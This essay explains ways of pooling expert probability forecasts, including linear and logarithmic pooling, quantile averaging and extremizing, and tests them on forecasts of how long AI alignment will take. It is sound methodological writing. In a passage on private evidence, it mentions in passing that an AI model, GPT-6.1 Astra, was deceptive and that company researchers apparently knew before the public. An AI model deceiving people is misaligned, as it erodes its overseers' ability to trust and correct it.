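The linear pool is roughly half the concerned group's estimate. Doubling that estimate roughly doubles the pool, while multiplying or dividing the sceptics' estimate by ten has little effect. The logarithmic pool responds to both groups, but that makes it depend on whether the sceptics mean 0.01%, 0.12% or 1%. People find it hard to distinguish such small probabilities, and few can say what evidence would move them from one to another. I would therefore not read much into the second digit of the 1.7%.

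**Which average should guide decisions?** The philosopher Toby Ord objected to Sevilla's default with an example about expected value, the sum of each possible result's value times its probability. One option is certain to be worth 10, and another is worth 500 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. One expert gives the risky option a 10% chance of success and another gives it 0.1%. Linear pooling gives about 5%, so the risky option has an expected value of about 25 and is the better choice. Logarithmic pooling gives about 1%, which lowers its expected value to about 5 and makes the certain option better.

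Ord then lowered the second expert's forecast to one in a billion. Under logarithmic pooling, one would then reject the risky option even if the prize were a thousand times larger. Ord found this absurd, since one of two trusted experts still gives a 10% chance of winning an enormous prize. He added that scientists often report tiny probabilities from a model without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong.

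The objection is a strong one for AI risk. Suppose a safety measure would prevent a catastrophe and cost 5% of what the catastrophe would destroy. The measure is worth paying for if the probability of catastrophe is 10%, but not if it is 1.7%. Under logarithmic pooling, the sceptics could block any such measure by becoming confident enough, even if the concerned group never changed its mind. But Ord's reasoning assumes a substantial chance that the higher forecast is right as it stands. A decision-maker who sees both forecasts as noisy readings of the same evidence need not accept that assumption.

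Linear pooling is not always the right guide to decisions either. In Ord's second example, two experts put the yearly chance that an institution will fail at 10% and 0.1%. Their forecasts imply expected lifespans of 10 and 1,000 years, which average 505 years. Pooling the yearly chances first gives an expected lifespan of about 20 years with linear pooling and about 100 with logarithmic pooling. Ord preferred to work out the consequences of each forecast separately and then combine them. This is sound whenever the quantity that matters is not proportional to the probability.

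The case for linear pooling is strongest when exactly one expert has the correct model and nobody knows which. If the two camps in Example A are equally likely to be right, the chance of success is half of 90% plus half of 2%, which is 46%. This follows from the ordinary rules of probability, and *Average probabilities, not log odds* relies heavily on this argument. Sevilla accepted the point in his exchange with Ord, but still favoured the geometric mean for experts who have already weighed the opposing arguments and reported an overall view.

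Even so, deferring to an average can be inconsistent. Elkin and Pettigrew consider a newcomer who would adopt either expert's forecast after hearing that expert alone. If the newcomer thinks the two experts might disagree, the newcomer cannot coherently adopt the linear average every time after hearing both. The same is true of many other pooling formulas.

The right combined estimate depends on how the experts reached their numbers, which cannot be worked out from the numbers alone. In Ord's simplest example, three players each get one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each says that the third player has a 50% chance of winning. Neither would say this while holding the king, so the third player must have it and is certain to win. Every kind of average of the two estimates, however, gives 50%.

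Alignment experts reached their estimates in different ways. Hubinger puts some probability on nearly every level of difficulty, which suggests that he has already given the rival views some weight. Averaging log-odds is a reasonable way to combine estimates from several people like him. The MIRI researchers and Garriga-Alonso look more like supporters of rival theories. If one of those theories is roughly right and the other is badly wrong, averaging the probabilities makes more sense.

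## How should whole timelines be combined?

Two experts may both give a low chance of success within ten years even though one expects it in year eleven and the other in year ninety. Surveys therefore often ask for a timeline, a set of probabilities spread over future years. For example, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute asked for timelines to artificial general intelligence in the eighth wave of its expert panel.

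Timelines are commonly written as density curves or lists of quantiles. A density curve is higher over the years the expert considers more likely, and the area under it is 100%. Each quantile is the date by which the expert gives the event a certain probability of having happened. The 50% quantile is the median.

### Three ways to combine two curves

In the formulas below, f₁(x) and f₂(x) are the heights of two experts' density curves at year x, Q₁(q) and Q₂(q) are the dates by which the experts put the probability at q, and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1.

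Mixture: f(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x)

Logarithmic pooling: f(x) = c × f₁(x)^w₁ × f₂(x)^w₂

Quantile averaging: Q(q) = w₁Q₁(q) + w₂Q₂(q)

A mixture is linear pooling applied to every year at once. Logarithmic pooling raises each expert's curve to the power of that expert's weight, multiplies the resulting curves, and uses the constant c to rescale the product so that its area is 100%. Any year that one expert considers nearly impossible gets little probability, so the pooled curve concentrates where the experts overlap. Quantile averaging averages dates, so the combined median is the average of the experts' medians, the combined 90% date is the average of their 90% dates, and so on.

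*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with two bell curves for the number of new infections. One has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the other has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 5. The mixture has two humps, one at each mean. Quantile averaging gives a single bell curve with a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 7.5. Logarithmic pooling would also give a single bell curve, but with a mean of 116, because it gives more weight to the more confident forecast.

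The mixture and the quantile average always have the same mean, but the mixture is at least as wide, because disagreement between the experts adds to its variance. In *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, Cooke (2022) points out that the spread of a quantile average does not depend on how far apart the experts' curves are.

### Example B

The camps in Example B have medians of 3 and 48 years, each with a standard deviation of 0.7 in natural-log years.

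| Method | Median | 90% range | Chance of success within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 12 years | 1.2 to 118 years | 38% |
| Logarithmic pooling | 12 years | 3.8 to 38 years | 11% |
| Averaging quantiles in years | 25.5 years | 8 to 81 years | 1% |

On a logarithmic time axis, the mixture has peaks at 3 and 48 years, and its median of 12 years falls in the dip between them. Logarithmic pooling has the same median, but its only peak is there. The optimists put only about 2% on needing more than 12 years, and the pessimists about 2% on needing less. Each camp gives about an 8% chance that the answer lies between 8 and 18 years, so the mixture does too. Logarithmic pooling gives that range 44%.

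The median is a poor summary of the mixture because it is sensitive to the weights. Raising the optimistic camp's weight from 50% to 60% lowers the mixture's median from 12 years to 6, while reducing the weight to 40% raises the median to 24. The five-year chance changes much less, to 46% with the higher weight and 31% with the lower. A report based on a mixture should therefore give the chances for several dates or show the whole curve.

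Another weakness of quantile averaging is that the result depends on how the camps express their timelines. Averaging medians of 3 and 48 years gives 25.5 years. Averaging the quantiles of the logarithm of the number of years would give a median of 12 years and, in this example, exactly the same curve as logarithmic pooling. Averaging the share of the remaining problem that researchers solve per year, 1/3 and 1/48, would give a median equivalent to 5.6 years. Neither the mixture nor the logarithmic pool of the densities changes with this choice.

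Averaging in plain years also gives the larger estimate most of the influence. If the optimists changed their median from 3 years to 3 months, the averaged median would fall only from 25.5 years to about 24. For quantities that could plausibly differ by a factor of ten or more, averaging on a logarithmic scale usually makes more sense, though the combined distribution still has only one peak.

### Why the five-year answers differ

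The optimists give a 77% chance of success within five years, and the pessimists give 0.06%. The mixture is the average of these figures, 38%.

With logarithmic pooling, the answer depends on how finely the outcomes are divided, as it did for the research approaches in Example A. Pooling the whole curves and then reading off the probability for the first five years gives 11%, but pooling only the two five-year probabilities gives 4%, because "later than five years" is then one outcome instead of many.

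When a solution after year five is treated as one outcome, the optimists give it 23% and the pessimists almost 100%, so they overlap a good deal and it gets most of the pooled probability. When that outcome is split into separate years, the overlap mostly disappears, because the optimists put most of their 23% on years five to ten and the pessimists put nearly all of their probability after year fifteen. The pooled chance of a solution after year five then falls, and the chance of an earlier one rises. If a survey had three answer boxes (within five years, five to twenty years, and later), the pooled chance of a solution within five years would be 9%.

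This dependence is harder to avoid for timelines than for research approaches, because time has no natural divisions. Pooling the densities amounts to using infinitely many boxes, which at least gives everyone the same convention.

### One quantity measured with error, or rival accounts?

Whether the combined distribution should have one peak or two depends on why the experts disagree. Howerton and colleagues recommend averaging out the differences when they resemble sampling error, and keeping them when the forecasts describe different ways the world might work.

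*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives an example in which logarithmic pooling is exactly right. An AI model fails on a certain kind of task at an unknown rate. One test finds 12 failures in 20 tasks, and another finds 18 in 20. Each test produces a probability curve for the failure rate, assuming that every rate was equally likely beforehand. The logarithmic pool of the two curves is the curve that a single test with 15 failures in 20 would produce. Both tests measure the same rate imperfectly, so a value in the middle is a natural guess. If the tests used entirely separate tasks, it would be better to add their results, which gives 30 failures in 40 and a narrower curve.

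Averaging probabilities suits the other case, in which only one account is right. Tammet and colleagues give the example of a question about "Cambridge", which could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts, but not something in between.

Howerton and colleagues tested both situations with simulated epidemics in a population of 1,000. Four models forecast the total number of cases in a year. They differed in how fast the disease spread, and immunity faded in two of them and lasted in the other two. With lasting immunity, the total stays below 1,000. With fading immunity, the disease may die out after one wave or persist and cause 1,500 to 2,000 cases. The mixture kept a hump at 1,500 to 2,000, but quantile averaging moved it down to between 1,000 and 1,500. The mixture scored better on 84% of the simulated outcomes.

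The result was different for the peak in weekly new cases. The disease reaches that peak before fading immunity matters, so the models disagreed mainly about the transmission rate. When the true rate was the average of the models' rates, quantile averaging scored better on 71% of the outcomes.

To check whether measurement error could plausibly explain the disagreement in Example B, suppose both camps are estimating the same number of years, with independent errors as large as their own curves imply. The difference between their estimates would then have a standard deviation of 0.7 × √2 = 0.99 in natural-log years. The actual difference is ln(48 / 3) = 2.77, or 2.8 standard deviations. A gap at least that large would occur about once in 200 cases, and less often if the camps shared evidence that pushed their errors in the same direction.

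So either the camps hold rival accounts, or at least one of them is much less accurate than it believes. If the true errors were twice as large as each camp claims, a gap this large would be unremarkable, occurring in about one in six cases, but both curves would need widening before pooling. The logarithmic pool would still have a median of 12 years, but its 90% range would be 1.2 to 120 years, about as wide as the mixture's, and the chance of success within five years would rise from 11% to 27%. Someone who prefers a single hump for camps this far apart therefore has good reason not to use the narrow one in the table.

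Rival accounts explain much of the disagreement about alignment. If present training methods keep working on more capable systems, a few more years may be enough. If they stop working once people can no longer check what a model does, researchers may have to start again with different methods. Neither account particularly supports a compromise of 12 years. But the mixture gives little probability to anything both camps overlooked, so it will look badly wrong if alignment takes 12 years for some third reason.

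The two kinds of disagreement can also occur together. Suppose three optimistic researchers have medians of 2, 3 and 4.5 years, and three pessimistic ones have medians of 32, 48 and 72 years. Researchers in the same camp share a view of the problem and differ about the details, so it is reasonable to average their quantiles on a logarithmic scale, which gives camp medians of 3 and 48 years. One can then mix the two camps' curves. Howerton and colleagues suggest this kind of two-step procedure when forecasts fall into groups with similar assumptions.

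Quantile averaging is also useful for filling a gap between two forecasts by the same person. In Cooke's example, experts estimate how widely a pollutant spreads 10 and 20 kilometres downwind, and someone needs a figure for 15 kilometres. A mixture of the two forecasts could be wider than the 20-kilometre forecast, even though uncertainty grows with distance. The same reasoning would apply if an expert gave one timeline for 1,000 alignment researchers and another for 10,000, and a planner wanted one for 5,000.

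### Experts who answer "never"

Some experts think alignment may be impossible, or that nobody will ever solve it. An answer of "never" can't be averaged with years, and survey forms often have no place for it. In the expert survey *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), some participants used the comment box to explain that their extreme answers meant a scenario would never happen or was impossible.

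Treating "never" as a real date can badly distort an average. If nine people say 20 years and a tenth enters 10,000 to mean "never", the mean is 1,018 years. Fitting a standard curve to each person's answers causes less distortion but still changes what the answers mean. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's forecast of when machines would outperform people at every task, then averaged the cumulative curves to get a mixture. A gamma distribution puts all of its probability on finite dates, so "never" becomes a very distant year. This hardly changes the mixture's probabilities for the next few decades, but it removes the distinction between "in 500 years" and "not at all".

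A better approach is to give "never" its own probability. Suppose in Example B the optimists put 2% on "never" and the pessimists 40%, and each camp spreads the rest over the same curve as before.

| Method | Never | Within five years | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 21% | 38% | 15 years |
| Logarithmic pooling | 45% | 6% | 31 years |
| Averaging quantiles in years | 40% | 0.6% | 49 years |

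One camp gives "never" a 2% chance and the other gives it 40%. The mixture averages these to 21% and leaves the five-year chance almost unchanged. Logarithmic pooling gives "never" 45%, more than either camp does. This method multiplies the camps' curves, and every year loses probability because the camps agree so little about when a solution would come. "Never" gains probability because it is a single outcome to which both camps give some weight. Pooling only the question of whether a solution will ever come gives "never" just 10%.

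Quantile averaging gives "never" the same 40% probability that the pessimists do. They have no date for reaching any probability of success above 60%, so those probabilities have no average date either. If the pessimists put more than half of their probability on "never", the combined median would also be "never", even if the optimists were certain of success within a year.

Question writers can avoid most of this by asking separately whether a solution will ever come and, assuming it does, when. The two answers can then be pooled with whichever method suits them. The first question should also define "never". One expert may believe that no method could work, while another believes that a method exists but that a catastrophe or a permanent ban on AI will end the research first. Only the first belief is about the difficulty of alignment.

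### Evidence from other fields

Most applications still use mixtures, according to a literature review in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026). The main objection to mixtures is that they can be too wide. If every expert is well calibrated, so that events they call 90% likely happen 90% of the time, a mixture of their differing forecasts will be underconfident. Taylor and Meng raise this problem in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023). They also raise the opposite problem for quantile averaging, which can give too narrow a forecast because experts are often overconfident. They treat the choice between mixtures and quantile averaging as one to settle by testing in each field.

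The best-known case for quantile averaging is *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013), which used forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Quantile averaging did better than the mixture both when the mixture was too wide and when it was too narrow. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) cites later work in which quantile averaging did better than linear and logarithmic pooling when the individual forecasts had large biases.

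Cooke reached nearly the opposite conclusion from 49 studies in which 530 experts answered questions about their own fields. The studies included 580 quantities with known true values, so he could test whether those values fell within the forecast ranges as often as the combined forecasts implied. The quantile average failed this test at the 5% level in 28 studies, and at the stricter 0.1% level in 15. The equally weighted mixture failed at the 5% level in 2 studies and at the 0.1% level in 1. The quantile averages were narrower, but in most of the studies they were too narrow. Their medians were also further from the truth, with a typical relative error of 0.63, compared with 0.43 for the mixture.

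Two of Cooke's studies show how hard it is to predict whether quantile averaging will work. In both, some experts' ranges did not overlap, and the experts were about equally precise on average. The mixture did well in both, but quantile averaging did well in one and extremely badly in the other because of where the true values happened to lie.

Which method does better can vary even within one subject. Yu, Taylor and Meng, in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, compared the two on forecasts of weekly Covid deaths in the United States as a whole, the 50 states and Washington D.C. Quantile averaging scored 12.5% better than the mixture for the national total, but 4.5% worse across all 52 series. In Utah, quantile averaging was better for the extremes of the curve and the mixture for the middle, while in Arkansas the reverse was true. Their own method, which moves gradually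 between the two, beat the mixture by 4% overall, but it has to learn from past outcomes, which don't exist for alignment timelines.

Economic forecasters also tend to disagree much less than the camps in Example B, so quantile averaging's success with growth and inflation is weak evidence for using it here. Cooke's results favor the mixture. Howerton and colleagues note that, when used in the wrong place, a mixture exaggerates the chance of extreme outcomes and quantile averaging understates it. In Example B, the logarithmic pool gives a 2% chance of success within three years, though half of the experts put it at 50%.

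## When should a combined forecast be pushed toward 0 or 1?

An average of expert forecasts can't be more extreme than the most extreme forecast, but the right combined forecast sometimes is. Neyman shows this with a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Two experts forecast tomorrow's flip, and both start at 50%. Each then sees a practice flip land heads and raises the forecast to two-thirds.

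If the two experts watched the same flip, the right combined forecast is also two-thirds, because the second expert has no new evidence. If they watched different flips, the coin has landed heads twice, and the right forecast is three-quarters. Linear and logarithmic pooling both give two-thirds in either case.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) uses the example of a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin, and experts forecast the probability that it has two heads. An expert who sees one flip land heads should say 67%. If two experts saw the same flip, their combined forecast should stay at 67%, but if they saw different flips that both landed heads, it should rise to 80%. So when two experts both say 67%, the right combined forecast may be 67%, 75% or 80%, depending on how much evidence the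 experts share, which can't be determined from their forecasts alone.

Extremizing is the usual correction. One pools the forecasts as before, then multiplies the log-odds of the pooled probability p by a factor a above 1 to get the final probability p*:

ln(p* / (1 − p*)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p))

A factor of 1.58 turns two-thirds into 75%, and a factor of 2 turns it into 80%. The right factor for the basket is 2 because the flips are independent once we know which coin is being flipped, so each expert's evidence counts in full. Neyman notes that the right factor for m experts whose evidence is independent in this sense is m. The factor is smaller for the coin of unknown bias because a second head is weaker evidence about tomorrow's flip than the first one was.

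### Why averages tend to be timid

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) argues that average probabilities are too close to 50% partly because the probability scale stops at 0 and 1. Suppose the evidence supports 95%, which is odds of 19 to 1. One forecaster overstates the odds fivefold and says 99%, while another understates them fivefold and says 79%. The errors are equal and opposite in log-odds, but the average probability is only 89%, because a forecast can be at most 5 percentage points too high but much further too low. The median avoids this effect, and averaging the log-odds arguably does too, so the effect gives little reason to push an average of log-odds further toward 0 or 1.

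Their other reason applies to every kind of average. Forecasters know that they have seen only part of the evidence, so they stay fairly close to where they started. Each is right to be cautious, but an average of their forecasts is too cautious for the group. If ten people start at 50% and each finds independent evidence that justifies 60%, any average of their forecasts is 60%. But each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 1.5, so all ten together give odds of 58 to 1, or 98%.

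Satopää and Ungar (2015) prove a general version of this. Even if each forecaster uses some body of evidence correctly, a weighted average of their differing forecasts does not match any possible body of evidence. They recommend moving the weighted average away from the average outcome. The proof does not cover forecasters who differ because some reason badly or they started from different assumptions.

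### When to pull the forecast back

"More extreme" has to mean further from some starting point. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2019) takes the base rate as that point, meaning the probability that everyone would give before seeing any evidence. It rains on about 10% of days in Phoenix, Arizona, so a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% forecast, even though it is closer to 50%.

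On their account, extremizing removes a double count. Each expert's forecast already includes the base rate, so an average of two forecasts includes it twice. For Neyman's coin with two separate flips, their formula gives each expert a weight of 0.75 and the base rate a weight of −0.5:

0.75 × 2/3 + 0.75 × 2/3 − 0.5 × 1/2 = 3/4

Evidence that the experts share creates a double count of its own. Suppose each expert sees two flips of the coin. An expert who sees two heads should say 75%, and one who sees a head and a tail should say 50%. (Lichtendahl and colleagues use loans that default or don't, but the arithmetic is the same.)

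| Experts' forecasts | Average | Correct if they saw four different flips | Correct if one flip was the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 75% | 75% | 83% | 80% |
| 75% and 50% | 62.5% | 67% | 60% |

In the bottom row, the shared flip must have been a head, since the first expert saw only heads. Together the experts saw two heads and one tail, which justifies a forecast of 60%. The average is too high because the shared head raised both forecasts while the tail lowered only one. Here one should move the average toward the base rate, which is the opposite of extremizing.

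Lichtendahl and colleagues find that the more evidence the experts share, the less one should extremize and the more often one should pull the forecast back toward the base rate. Pulling back can occasionally be right even when all the evidence is private. In their model of whether a new product will make a profit, with a base rate of 19%, forecasts of 36% and 11% average 23%, but the correct combined forecast is 22%.

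They also give a formula for the total weight on k experts' forecasts when the experts are equally well informed and the evidence of any two has the same correlation, ρ. The total is k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), and the base rate gets whatever weight brings the sum to 1. For two experts, the total is 2 when ρ is zero, 1.33 when it is 0.5 and 1.05 when it is 0.9. For a hundred experts, the totals at the same correlations are 100, 1.98 and 1.11. These weights apply on a transformed probability scale, so they are only a rough guide to a. But they show why having many experts does not justify a large push if those experts have read the same things.

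### How far to go when the overlap is unknown

Usually nobody knows how much evidence the experts share, so Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, look for the rule that does best in the worst case, where an adversary decides what each expert knows. They score a rule by comparing its improvement on the starting point with that of someone who has all the experts' evidence.

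The adversary's one constraint is roughly that additional experts bring diminishing returns. Without such a constraint, no rule can guarantee anything. For example, suppose two experts each know one random digit, 0 or 1, and the question is whether the digits differ. Both would say 50%, although together they know the answer.

| Number of experts | Copying a random expert | Averaging | Averaging, then pushing away from a known starting point |
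|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 76% |
| 3 | 33% | 52% | 60% |
| 7 | 14% | 25% | 31% |

The table shows the share of the possible improvement that each method guarantees. The recommended factor is 1.29 for two experts and 1.42 for three, and it never exceeds about 1.73 for any number of experts. Ten experts with fully independent evidence could justify a factor of 10, but ten who had all seen the same evidence would justify a factor of 1. The rule has to do tolerably well in both cases.

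The gain from extremizing depends on knowing the starting point. Neyman and Roughgarden show that without it, no method can do much better than averaging, and with two experts no method can do better at all. Knowing that the evidence is independent would not be enough either. In *Robust forecast aggregation* (2018), Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky show that when many experts receive independent evidence of the same unknown kind, no way of combining their forecasts does better in the worst case than always saying 50%.

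These factors were derived for estimates of quantities such as economic growth. In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, Sevilla applies them to log-odds and tentatively recommends the result as a default. After reading a draft, Neyman thought it was unclear what the starting point means when combining probabilities, and he argued that the factor should ultimately come from data on past forecasts.

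One of the theory's two authors also commented that experts who agree closely probably share more evidence, so their forecasts need less extremizing. By the same reasoning, forecasts as far apart as those in Example A would need a lot of extremizing, but only if the camps disagree because they have seen different evidence.

### Where to push from

With a starting point other than 50%, one multiplies the distance from that point. If L is the pooled log-odds and L₀ the log-odds of the starting point, the extremized log-odds are:

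L* = L₀ + a × (L − L₀)

In Example A, the camps say 90% and 2%, and the logarithmic pool is 30%, with log-odds of −0.85. The effect of applying a factor of 2.5 depends on the starting point. If the starting point is 50%, L₀ is zero, so the log-odds become −2.12 and the forecast falls to 11%. If it is 10%, L₀ is −2.20 and the pool's log-odds are 1.35 higher. Multiplying that distance by 2.5 brings the log-odds to 1.18, and the forecast rises to 76%.

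| Starting point | a = 1.29 | a = 2 | a = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 18% | 4% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 16% | 11% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 20% | 33% | 42% | 49% |
| 10% | 39% | 62% | 76% |
| 5% | 44% | 78% | 91% |

Any starting point above 30% pushes the forecast down, and any below 30% pushes it up. Even the cautious factor of 1.29 leaves a 14-point gap between the results for starting points of 50% and 10%. Using the linear pool of 46% as the forecast doesn't help, since a factor of 2.5 turns it into 40% with a starting point of 50% and 95% with a starting point of 10%. A factor of 2.5 is also hard to justify for two camps, because even fully independent evidence would call for only 2. To justify 2.5, one would also have to believe that each camp's own estimate was too close to the starting point.

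Many methods assume that forecasters started at 50%. Peker and Wilkening (2025) warn in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs* that this can make a forecast worse when the forecasters share a misleading starting point. Suppose everyone starts at 70%, and private evidence then lowers the average to 60%. Multiplying the forecast's distance from 50% by 2.5, measured in log odds, raises it to 73%, even though the evidence pointed down. Multiplying its distance from 70% by the same factor lowers it to 44%.

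Past outcomes supply a starting point for some questions. Sevilla could start from 36%, the share of resolved yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that had come out "yes", but no such record exists for alignment.

If the base rate comes from comparable problems instead, it depends largely on which problems the analyst chooses. On Chris Olah's scale, someone who thinks alignment resembles the Apollo programme would start from a high base rate, and someone who thinks it resembles P versus NP would start close to zero. The experts already disagree about how hard a problem alignment resembles, so an analyst who chooses the base rate is in effect adding a third opinion to the pool. With a factor of 2.5, that opinion can outweigh both camps.

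A commenter on Sevilla's essay suggested getting the starting point from trained forecasters who know little about the subject and do little research before answering. Comparing the experts' forecasts with theirs would then show what specialist evidence adds. This would at least keep the analyst from picking the number. But generalists also need a comparison to start from, and for alignment they would face the same choice between Apollo and P versus NP.

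In the 2022 draft of their paper, Peker and Wilkening estimate the forecasters' common starting point by also asking each forecaster to predict the average forecast of the others. Forecasters whose evidence raised their own forecast should expect the others' average to be lower than theirs, and those whose evidence lowered it should expect the average to be higher. The forecast at which someone would expect the others' average to equal their own is therefore an estimate of the common starting point.

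Suppose the optimists in Example A expect an average of 58% and the pessimists expect 14%. A straight line through these answers puts the starting point at 26%, and pushing the logarithmic pool away from that point by a factor of 2.5 in log-odds moves it from 30% to 37%. But the method assumes that everyone started from the same probability, so 26% would not describe either group if the optimists started at 70% and the pessimists at 5%.

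### Do the alignment camps hold different evidence?

Judging by what they publish, the camps share most of their evidence. Garriga-Alonso and Hubinger, for example, agree about current models but not about future ones. They disagree mostly about priors and about how far to trust theoretical arguments when there are no experiments to test them. Interviews by the Forecasting Research Institute also point to differences in worldview. Satopää and colleagues expect the right amount of extremizing to increase with expertise and human diversity, and decrease with collaboration, shared resources and the difficulty of the problem. Alignment researchers are experts, but they also read each other's work, and the problem is very hard.

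The camps' long disagreement is evidence that they don't hold much private information. Neyman describes a 1976 theorem by Robert Aumann, which shows that two people who start from the same probabilities and update correctly must have equal estimates if each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Scott Aaronson later showed that such people can quickly get close to agreement by taking turns stating their estimates. The camps have been doing roughly this for years and are still far apart, so they probably started from different probabilities or don't trust each other to weigh evidence correctly. In either case, the usual argument for extremizing does not apply, because it assumes that everyone starts from the same probabilities and reasons soundly.

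Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, use the same distinction to choose a formula, favouring the geometric mean when opinions rest on shared information and multiplication when they rest on private information. In Example A, multiplying the odds gives 16% instead of 30%. If the camps are better described as rival theories, the linear pool of 46% is the right answer, and there is no reason to extremize it.

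The best argument for extremizing here is that some experts have private evidence. Staff at AI companies see unreleased models, failed training runs and internal safety tests that outsiders see later or never. OpenAI's researchers, for example, presumably knew that GPT-6.1 Astra was deceptive before the public did. If several companies have separately found that a method works, or that it fails, their combined evidence is stronger than any one employee's forecast suggests.

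People can also take different evidence from the same papers. In the model of Satopää and colleagues, only the information that forecasters use matters. Two people who hear the same campaign speech may give different forecasts because one attends to the content and the other to the audience. Similarly, one alignment researcher may rely mainly on experiments with current models and another on theory about future ones. If each uses their part of the evidence well, the combined forecast should add the parts together.

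But both arguments support adding particular evidence, and extremizing the whole pool is a poor way to do that. Suppose both camps in Example A started at 50%, and the optimists' odds of 9 to 1 come partly from laboratory results that only they have seen. They read the public evidence as giving odds of 3 to 1, and the private results multiply those odds by 3. The pessimists' odds of 1 to 49 come from public evidence alone. It then makes sense to average the two readings of the public evidence and count the private results in full, which gives 43%. The ordinary logarithmic pool gives 30% because it counts the private results at only half strength. Extremizing that forecast away from 50% would push it below 30%, even farther from 43%.

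If the pessimists instead had private results that were equally strong but pointed toward failure, the same calculation would give 20%. The forecasts are 90% and 2% in both cases, but the right correction is up in one and down in the other, so we need to know who holds the private evidence and which way it points.

Colleagues at a company also often share private evidence. Leike and Hubinger both work at Anthropic and presumably see many of the same internal results, yet Leike sounds considerably more hopeful. Treating their forecasts as independent would repeat the mistake with the shared coin flip.

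A survey could measure some of this private evidence by asking company staff for two forecasts, one based only on public evidence and one based on everything they know. Dividing the odds in the second forecast by the odds in the first would show how strong the private evidence is without revealing what it is. The analyst could then count each company's private evidence once and average the rest. Staff might find it hard to set aside what they know, and some would not be free to answer, but even rough answers would be a better guide than applying a single factor to everyone.

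## What do past forecasts show about which rule and whose judgment to trust?

The right way to pool forecasts depends on how the experts reached them, which is hard to observe. Researchers can instead test several pooling rules on the same past forecasts and see which comes closest to what happened. They can also check whether some groups of forecasters deserve more trust than others.

### Tests of the pooling rules

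Sevilla relied mainly on one test when he recommended averaging log-odds. In *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (2014), Satopää, Baron and colleagues pooled the forecasts of 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions and graded the results with the Brier score. Averaging the log-odds did better than averaging the probabilities or taking the median, and extremizing the averaged log-odds did best. The best extremizing factor lay between 1.16 and 3.92.

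Sevilla suggested 2.5, near the middle of that range, as a rule of thumb. But the two ends of the range give very different results. In Example A, with a starting point of 50%, a factor of 1.16 moves the logarithmic pool from 30% to 27%, and a factor of 3.92 moves it to 3.5%.

A commenter on Sevilla's essay ran a similar test on 847 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, where the typical question had 78 forecasters. In the table, lower scores are better, and the last two columns give more weight to recently updated forecasts.

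| Method | Brier score, equal weights | Logarithmic penalty, equal weights | Brier score, recent forecasts favoured | Logarithmic penalty, recent forecasts favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of log-odds | 0.130 | 0.409 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| The same, extremized by 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.430 | 0.115 | 0.386 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.417 | 0.121 | 0.380 |
| Average of probabilities | 0.138 | 0.438 | 0.122 | 0.392 |

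Averaging the log-odds again beat averaging the probabilities. Extremizing barely changed the Brier score and worsened the logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The commenter thought that Metaculus forecasters had been underconfident before about 2020, and that extremizing stopped helping once they improved.

A rule with little theoretical merit did slightly better than any in the table. It takes the geometric mean of the probabilities without rescaling, which always shifts the answer toward "no". For forecasts of 80% and 99%, it gives 89%, while averaging the log-odds gives 95%. The commenter included it because Metaculus users tended to overestimate the chance of "yes", so a rule can evidently score best on such a test by correcting one crowd's bias.

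The choice of rule also mattered less than the choice of forecasts. Switching from probabilities to log-odds lowered the Brier score by about 0.007, while favouring recent forecasts lowered it by about 0.015.

Older tests found smaller differences or favoured the plain average. In 1978, David Seaver found that the two averages did about equally well on 100 trivia questions answered by 11 groups of four people. The individual answers stayed between 5% and 95%, where the two averages are usually close.

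Chen, Chu and colleagues (2005), in *Information Markets vs. Opinion Pools*, studied an online contest in which 1,966 people forecast 210 American football games. The plain average of the probabilities had a mean squared error of 0.217 and the logarithmic pool had 0.225, a difference that was not statistically significant. The logarithmic pool gave more extreme probabilities, so it had a smaller error than the average on the typical game but a larger one when the favourite lost. Lower-ranked participants forecast 0% or 100% more often than the leaders, and adding their forecasts eventually made the logarithmic pool worse by most measures. The plain average stayed about as accurate with everyone included.

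Both pools picked the winner in 144 of the 210 games, which shows why counting correct picks is a poor way to compare rules. Tammet and colleagues make the same point with forecasts of 30% and 80%. Different rules combine these into probabilities from 55% to 86%, all of which count as a "yes".

In *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) tried a larger set of methods on three datasets. Most of the methods were about equally accurate, and most beat both the simple average and the median. On ordinary questions, the evidence slightly favors averaging log-odds over averaging probabilities.

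### Why the tests say little about alignment

The forecasts in these tests were much less extreme than the ones that divide the alignment camps. The Metaculus analysis covered only forecasts from 1% to 99%, and Chen and colleagues replaced every 0% forecast with 1% before pooling. Neither dataset could include a forecast like 0.12%, the sceptical group's estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study.

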